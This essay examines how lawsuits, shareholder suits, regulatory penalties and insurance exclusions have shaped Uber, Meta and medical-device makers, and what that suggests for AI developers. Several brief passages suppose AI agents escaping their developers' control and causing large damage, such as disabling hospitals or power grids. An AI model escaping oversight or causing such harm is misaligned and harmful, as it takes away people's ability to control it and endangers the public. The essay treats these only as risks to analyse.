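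Uber and Lyft asked Judge Schulman to wait for other court cases or for the November election. Schulman, who now oversees the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, refused. In his *Order on People's Motion*, he wrote that the companies were not "entitled to an indefinite postponement of their day of reckoning". He also thought low demand for rides during the pandemic might make it a good time for the companies to change. California won its order without a trial, 97 days after filing the complaint.

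On 12 August, Uber (2020) applied for a stay. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that Uber would probably have to shut down in California for a time because it could not hire its drivers quickly enough. Lyft announced on 20 August that it would stop service that night. The appeals court stayed the injunction the same day, and both companies kept operating.

The California Court of Appeal (2020) attached conditions to the stay so that the companies could not claim a second time to be unprepared. Each chief executive had to swear by 4 September that the company had a plan to comply. If the companies lost both the appeal and the vote on Proposition 22, they would have 30 days to carry out their plans after the appeal formally ended.

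Proposition 22 allowed app companies to keep treating drivers as contractors, while guaranteeing drivers some benefits, such as minimum earnings for time spent on trips. Uber, Lyft and other app companies had begun preparing it in 2019, well before the injunction, and spent about $200 million on the campaign. Uber also used its app to campaign among drivers. Some drivers called this coercive and asked a judge to stop it, but the San Francisco Superior Court (2020) refused six days before the election, partly because the drivers had waited since August to sue.

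About 59% of voters approved the measure. Uber's shares rose almost 15% the next day, adding roughly $9 billion to its market value, which made the campaign a very good investment for the company.

The companies then asked the California Court of Appeal to reconsider its ruling. The court declined but said they could ask the trial judge to lift the injunction, according to its *Order Modifying Opinion; and Order Denying Petitions for Rehearing* (2020). The state's Supreme Court also left the ruling in place, as At the Lectern's *Supreme Court won't disturb preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft* (2021) reports. California had won in court at every stage but one, and the drivers still did not become employees. The state's Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in 2024.

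### Whether AI companies could do the same

In the Uber case, a California judge was willing to disrupt a service that millions of people used. California's suit against OpenAI relies on one of the same laws, so that case makes an early order against OpenAI more plausible.

OpenAI would have a harder time than Uber winning politically. Uber's customers could easily understand that they might lose their rides, but California's suit concerns tests that ChatGPT's users never see. OpenAI could get their attention by threatening to withdraw ChatGPT from the state, but it would have to explain why safer tests made that necessary.

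AI companies and their backers have the money for a ballot campaign like Uber's. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot in November 2026, so they may be less friendly to AI companies than Californians were to Uber. A state ballot measure also cannot change federal law, so it would not help a developer that lost a copyright case.

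### What shareholders won

Uber's shareholders sued over its falling share price, alleging that its IPO documents had misled them about its finances, its aggressive approach to the law and its passengers' safety. Uber settled in 2024 for $200 million, about 2.5% of what it had raised in the IPO and less than two days of its revenue at the time.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, listed on 18 May 2012 and sold $16 billion of shares at $38 each. By September the price had fallen below $18. Shareholders alleged that Facebook had privately warned analysts at the banks handling the offering that its revenue would be lower than expected, because users were moving to phones, where it showed few advertisements. Ordinary investors had not received the same warning. Facebook settled in 2018 for $35 million, about 0.2% of the offering.

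Neither settlement required a change to the product. The fall in Facebook's share price probably affected its products more than the lawsuit did, by making the company expand advertising on phones quickly. Phone ads brought in more than half of its advertising revenue by the end of 2013. This fits the worry that disappointed shareholders may push an AI company to release models sooner.

A later suit, against Facebook, is more relevant to what AI companies tell investors. Facebook had warned investors that someone could misuse its users' data, but shareholders said it already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed them to sue over this warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling stands.

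An AI company that describes escaped agents as a future risk could face the same claim if any of its agents have already escaped. This adds to its exposure under Section 11, but the company can protect itself by disclosing the incidents, without having to delay a model.

### The $5 billion penalty

The Cambridge Analytica scandal also led to a record penalty. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order on users' privacy. That was about 33 days of its 2018 revenue.

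Investors had expected the FTC settlement. In April, Facebook's shares rose almost 6% the day after the company said it might have to pay up to $5 billion, though it had also reported strong revenue. In July, they rose 1.8% on the day news broke that the FTC had approved the settlement. Investors could accept a known sum more easily than an unlimited risk, and the settlement left Facebook's main business intact.

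The settlement also imposed duties for 20 years. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launching it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify regularly that the company was complying, and an outside assessor would check the company's work. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the deal, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the business model that had caused the violations.

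These reviews are a useful precedent for AI because they apply before release. Completing them can delay a launch, but Facebook itself decides whether to go ahead. In 2025, Meta planned to have AI carry out most of its product risk reviews, which would speed up launches. A similar rule would slow AI developers only if an outsider could reject an inadequate review.

### The first verdicts over young users

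Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from most liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs therefore sued Meta over its own design choices, such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. The New Mexico Department of Justice describes this approach as a deliberate way around the law. AI developers probably have less protection, because a chatbot generates its own answers.

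| Case | Result in 2026 | Required product changes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, harm to children | $375 million on 24 March and $567 million on 6 August | Limits on teenagers' accounts for five years | Meta said it would appeal |
| Kaley, a young woman in Los Angeles | $6 million on 25 March | None | Meta appealed in July |
| 47 states | Settlement of about $17 billion on 26 August | Limits on teenagers' accounts for ten years | Changes due within months |
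| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion on 21 October | None reported | Meta said it would appeal |

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed, and Google planned to do the same.

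Meta took in $6 million about every 16 minutes in 2025. But thousands of similar cases are pending, and a thousand awards of this size would total $6 billion. TikTok and Snap had settled with Kaley before the trial.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for misleading the public about dangers to children. A jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The total was less than a fifth of what the state wanted, and Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

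A judge then decided separately whether Meta had created a public nuisance. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that it had, and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment. He also required several changes for users under 18 in New Mexico:

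- no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined
- no push notifications at night or during school hours, with some exceptions
- hidden "like" counts unless a parent agrees to show them
- no romantic or sexualised conversations with Meta's AI chatbots.

Biedscheid refused to restrict the features that matter most to Meta's business. He agreed that videos that play automatically, endless feeds and recommendation algorithms contributed to addictive use. But he thought restricting them might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, and would unfairly damage Meta while its competitors kept the same features. He compared the state's demands about algorithms to putting a factory in receivership to stop its pollution. Many of the measures he ordered came from Meta's own proposals.

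An AI developer could make the same argument about competitors, as OpenAI has in response to California. The order on chatbots is less helpful to developers. Meta had expressed surprise that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed, and Biedscheid replied that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Families suing OpenAI could cite that reasoning, although it does not bind courts in other states.

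Meta said it would appeal the ruling, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. The five-year period for the changes pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The two awards totaled $942 million, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025.

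### The settlement with 47 states

The states' joint settlement went further than Biedscheid's order. Meta agreed to it a week into a trial before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had also presided over Musk's case against OpenAI. Zuckerberg was due to testify, and Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought such a figure very unlikely, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

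Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day on its apps, PPC Land reports. Teenagers also cannot use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. for the first five years, or between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. for the next five, according to Daily Journal. Meta must verify users' ages with a system that outsiders test every year. Default settings hide "like" counts and silence notifications during school hours, but parents can override them.

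Biedscheid had hesitated to impose strict age checks on one company alone. Meta could agree to them voluntarily, and had a strong reason to, because a jury might award a huge sum. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that Meta must make the changes "within months". The joint investigation of OpenAI by 42 attorneys general could end in a similar settlement, but probably only if the states get close to a trial with large penalties at stake.

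Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12 times larger than the next largest privacy settlement by a big technology company in the past four years (Hong, 2026, *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*). But Meta can absorb it more easily than the total suggests, because it pays over a decade and the average annual cost is about three days of its 2025 revenue. Meta may end up losing more money from teenagers using its products less.

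### New Mexico's second case

New Mexico had also sued over Cambridge Analytica, and declined to join a settlement between Facebook and 48 other states. In September 2026, a jury found that Meta had deceived Facebook's users about privacy and other matters. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, about 20 for every person in the state. The legal maximum was about $219 billion, but Judge Francis Mathew reduced the penalty to $25 billion (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*), or about $570 per violation.

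The New Mexico fine is Meta's largest ever, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), and equals about 45 days of the company's 2025 revenue. Until Meta pays, the amount grows by 15% a year, or roughly $10 million a day at first, so a long appeal could be expensive if Meta loses.

ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports that the company's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the ruling made it "all but impossible to do business" in New Mexico. He was confident that Meta would win on appeal. Leaving a state of about two million people would cost Meta little revenue, but Meta would still owe the money.

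The number of violations will matter just as much in California's suit against OpenAI. An appeals court may still reduce Meta's penalty further.

### From mass use to the first verdict

| Milestone | Date | Time until the first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook opens to anyone aged 13 or over | September 2006 | 19½ years |
| Facebook lists | May 2012 | Almost 14 years |
| Instagram reaches 100 million monthly users | February 2013 | 13 years |
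| *The Wall Street Journal* reports on Meta's internal research about teenagers | September 2021 | 4½ years |
| A group of states sues | October 2023 | 2 years and 5 months |
| New Mexico sues over harm to children | December 2023 | 2 years and 3 months |
| The first jury finds against Meta | 24 March 2026 | |

Most of this time passed before the states sued. People first had to notice the harm, find evidence that Meta knew about it and work out a legal theory that avoided Section 230. The courts then took only a little over two years.

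Plaintiffs have moved much faster against AI companies. The Raines sued OpenAI less than three years after ChatGPT's launch. If their case took as long as New Mexico's, a verdict would come around the end of 2027, five years after the launch. Plaintiffs can also learn from the social media trials how to present a case about product design to a jury.

Meta's endless feeds and "like" counts stayed much the same for years, so a court could still change them in 2026. AI companies replace their models much sooner, so a ruling on one model may come too late. A judge can partly solve this problem by regulating a type of product. Biedscheid's order covers Meta's chatbots in general, so Meta cannot escape it by releasing a new model.

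The federal government is also much more interested in AI than it was in Uber or Instagram. It uses frontier models for defence and wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Federal support could help OpenAI resist state restrictions in a way that Uber could not. But the government's interest does not always favour deployment. In June, it led the government to take Anthropic's models off the market.

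Harm from AI could also happen much faster. Biedscheid could look at a decade of data on teenagers' depression and suicide, and then order Meta to pay for treatment. That was too late for many of the teenagers, but the state could still reduce further harm. If AI agents disabled hospitals or power grids across a country, most of the damage might happen within hours. A court could compensate some victims years later, but only action before the release or within the first few hours could prevent much of the harm.

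## What studies of many firms show

The cases of Napster, Uber and Meta are well known partly because the companies or the sums were large. If a small company drops a product before launch because of a lawsuit, outsiders may never hear of it. Economists reduce this problem by comparing many companies. Their studies suggest that lawsuits delay new products mainly in the product category the lawsuit targets, and that newly listed companies keep innovating but take fewer risks. Most of the studies measure patents or research spending, though, and a company can do less research without delaying its next product.

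### Moderate and extreme liability

Some liability seems to encourage research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using their spending on liability insurance to measure legal risk. Higher liability costs were associated with more research at low to moderate levels, probably because companies wanted safer designs, but with less research at very high levels. For a company with average liability costs, the effect was a 15% increase in research spending relative to sales.

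This comparison can't fully separate cause from effect. Companies that do a lot of research may pay more for insurance because their products are new and insurers don't know the risks. If the pattern holds for AI, Anthropic's settlement with authors looks like a moderate cost for a company of its size, while the suit that closed Ross Intelligence was an extreme cost for a start-up.

Medical implants provide better evidence of cause and effect, because legal risk rose suddenly for companies that had done nothing to bring it about. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its devices. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Suppliers responded by withdrawing from the entire implant market, which also hurt makers of other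 devices, such as heart valves.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, a draft of an article they published in 2022, examined US medical device patents applied for from 1985 to 1995. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in implant patenting with the change in patenting of other medical devices. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices, even with jaw and breast implants left out. American companies' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign polymers. Weaker demand for implants is an unlikely explanation, because it would have hurt both American and foreign companies.

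The suppliers' own patenting did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of their sales. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from such suits if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the injuries some of those devices would have caused, so the suits' net harm may have been smaller.

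### New products during a lawsuit

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) comes closer to measuring deployment. It tracks when 45 leading medical device companies applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new products between 1995 and 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of liability suits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply in the product category at issue. Other companies in that category also became less likely to apply, but by a smaller amount.

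The slowdown did not spread to other categories, even technologically similar ones, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The companies did not file fewer patents either. Devices they introduced during and after the suits were less likely than earlier ones to be involved in deaths and injuries.

A company with an ageing product might both attract suits and have few new ideas, so a simple comparison could mislead. Galasso and Luo therefore used two rule changes that affected how likely people were to sue. The FDA had kept some reports of harm out of its public database. In 2008, the Supreme Court protected devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state-law claims, and suits over them fell. Both tests confirmed that litigation reduced new product introductions.

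In theory, a suit could have had the opposite effect, because it makes the old product more expensive to keep selling and may make customers willing to pay more for a safer one. But litigation also takes money and managers' time, and plaintiffs may present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective.

Economists also disagree about whether delaying a launch is good for safety. Galasso and Luo cite a model by Dawid and Muehlheusser in which strict liability delays a launch, reduces sales and so gives the company less reason to invest in safety. In a model by Baumann and Heine, competition makes companies launch too early, and punitive damages can correct this. Baumann and Heine's model is closer to the Raines' allegation that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o.

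The slowdown is probably narrow in AI too. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, and OpenAI postponed erotica, but both kept developing other products. The 40% figure is less likely to apply to AI. A device company needs permission before it can sell a new product, whereas an AI developer can change a chatbot in days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. A frontier model also has many uses, so its developer can restrict the one that attracts lawsuits and release the model for the rest.

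### Suits that follow the money

Patent suits can reduce a company's research spending. *Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) examines suits brought against listed companies from 2005 to 2015 by patent holders that made no products, such as NTP in the BlackBerry case. Companies that lost or settled cut their research and development spending by roughly 20% compared with similar companies.

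These patent holders sued companies with plenty of cash, even when the cash came from a business unrelated to the patent. They were also more likely to sue companies already busy with other litigation. Anthropic and OpenAI fit both descriptions, so they can expect more such suits.

However, Cohen and colleagues found no similar pattern in other kinds of litigation, including injury and securities cases, so their results give no reason to think that bereaved families choose defendants because they have cash. The 20% cut is also a poor guide to what Anthropic will do, because its settlement was small compared with the money it has raised. A smaller developer that had to pay a settlement out of its research budget would be more likely to delay its next model.

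### When the harm is larger than the company

Damages can deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains the economist Steven Shavell's point that a company has no financial reason to consider liability beyond its assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages it might owe.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and extra testing would cost $300 million and reduce that chance to 0.5%. The testing would prevent $500 million of expected harm (0.5% of $100 billion), so it would benefit society overall. But even if courts always make the company pay as much as it can, the testing is worth the cost to the company only if it has enough to lose.

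| Company's assets | Expected damages it avoids by testing | Cost of testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $300 million | No |
| $60 billion | $300 million | $300 million | It breaks even |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $300 million | Yes |

Testing is slightly cheaper for a company that could go bankrupt, because in bankruptcy it would have lost the testing money anyway. In this example, that lowers the cost for the poorest company by only about $1.5 million, because a disaster is so unlikely.

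*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites studies of environmental damage, including one of oil and gas drilling, as evidence that real companies do behave this way. Trout also asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. In mid-2025, it seemed plausible that such a bill would bankrupt Anthropic. By October 2026, Anthropic had more than six times that amount in cash.

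A successful listing makes a company easier to deter, because it has more to lose. But Amodei has warned that escaped AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which might still exceed what Anthropic could pay. Damages also could not deter a company from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Start-ups are even less able to pay for the harm they cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* gives the example of small companies that sell automated legal help to thousands of people and could not compensate them all for a systematic error.

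Trout favors requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. A company would pay for the risk in advance through its premiums, and an insurer could charge less for safer practices or refuse cover. If the law banned releases without cover, an insurer could stop a release by refusing it. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents, so the insurer would have to monitor it closely. Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in such a rule but did not fund the research.

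Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that injury suits are useful for governing how people use AI but badly suited to frontier development. He says judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, and developers would face great uncertainty in the meantime. The medical device studies partly support this argument, since uncertainty about liability drove suppliers out of the implant market. But they also show that ordinary suits against a manufacturer did much narrower damage and led to safer products.

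### Insurers are excluding AI

Many insurers are removing AI cover from ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, filed terms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies from January 2026, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, which leaves room for disputes over who pays.

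*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers were selling cover for particular problems, such as false answers or declining model performance, while others were excluding AI. The study relied mostly on public material, so its results show what insurers advertise, which may differ from what they would pay.

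Insurers are most concerned that thousands of businesses depend on the same few models. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from the many customers without a loss pay for the few who have one. A fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) expects insurers' AI exclusions to slow the use of AI. A hospital or law firm that can't insure against a chatbot's mistakes may well decide not to use one. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in 2026 as the exclusions spread, so any effect on overall demand has been small so far.

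Insurers have less power over the developers themselves. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its settlement with authors. Anthropic kept releasing models anyway, because no general rule requires a developer to have insurance.

### Which suppliers might withdraw

The implant study suggests that a lawsuit can slow an industry by affecting companies other than the main defendant. DuPont stood to earn little from selling to implant makers and risked losing a great deal. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to leave a market when harms are hard to predict and the suppliers' customers are small enough to go bankrupt. They name AI as a field where this could happen.

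Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is very different from DuPont because it earns most of its revenue from AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have other large businesses, but they have invested so heavily in AI that they are more likely to demand contractual protection from developers than to stop renting them computers. Insurers are most like DuPont because AI is a small part of their business, the possible losses are hard to estimate, and many have already started to withdraw.

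Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also suppliers, because they sell access to their models to start-ups that build products for patients, teenagers or people with legal problems. If one of these start-ups harmed its customers and went bankrupt, the customers would look for a richer defendant, as Vitek's patients did. Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI. A developer worried about such claims could forbid therapy apps, for example, and keep selling the same model to programmers. This would hurt the start-ups but need not delay the developer's next release.

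### What changes after a listing

A stock market listing seems to make a company's own research less original without reducing the amount. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed in the same year but withdrew. The two groups might have differed from the start, so Bernstein used Nasdaq movements in the two months after each filing to isolate the effect of listing. A fall in the index made companies more likely to withdraw for reasons that had little to do with their own research.

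Going public caused other patents to cite a company's patents about 40% less often over the next five years, but did not change how many patents the company produced. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other businesses, whose patents made up almost a third of their portfolios.

These results don't imply slower deployment. One explanation Bernstein considers is that new capital lets a company concentrate on selling what it has already invented. *Going Public* (2015) similarly predicts that listed companies will introduce more innovations but fewer breakthroughs. For an AI company, that could mean frequent upgrades and less work on unfamiliar methods, including new approaches to safety.

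Anthropic may change less than the companies in Bernstein's sample. In an earlier draft of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein 2011), the decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, perhaps because such executives are harder to remove. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes, and Musk controls SpaceX. Bernstein's results also apply most directly to companies that would abandon a listing when the market falls, but Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November even though the Nasdaq had just fallen sharply.

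Fear of shareholder suits may reduce the money a listing raises. Companies often underprice their shares, selling them for less than they fetch on the first day of trading. Investors who have made a profit have less reason to sue, and a lower offering price reduces the damages they could claim under Section 11.

Lowry and Shu (2002), in *Litigation risk and IPO underpricing*, found that companies with a higher risk of being sued underpriced their IPO shares more, and that underpricing reduced their expected legal costs. They estimated both effects together because either effect can obscure the other in a simple comparison.

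Later studies disagree about whether litigation risk increases underpricing. *Securities litigation, withdrawal risk and initial public offerings* examined filings from 1996 to 2005 and found that riskier companies paid their banks slightly higher fees but did not underprice more. *The insurance effect of IPO underpricing on litigation risk revisit* (Zhu, 2012) used a different statistical method and found no systematic link. But *Litigation risk and IPO underpricing* (Chen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found more underpricing in parts of the United States with more liberal federal judges, where shareholder lawsuits tend to do better. The effect was stronger for companies with a lot of money.

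Even if the risk of lawsuits led the biggest AI companies to underprice their shares heavily when going public, the cost would probably not delay a release. SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares, which closed their first day $25.95 above the offering price, so the company gave up about $14.4 billion. That is less than two quarters of its AI division's capital spending, and lawsuits can explain only part of it, since companies underprice for many other reasons.
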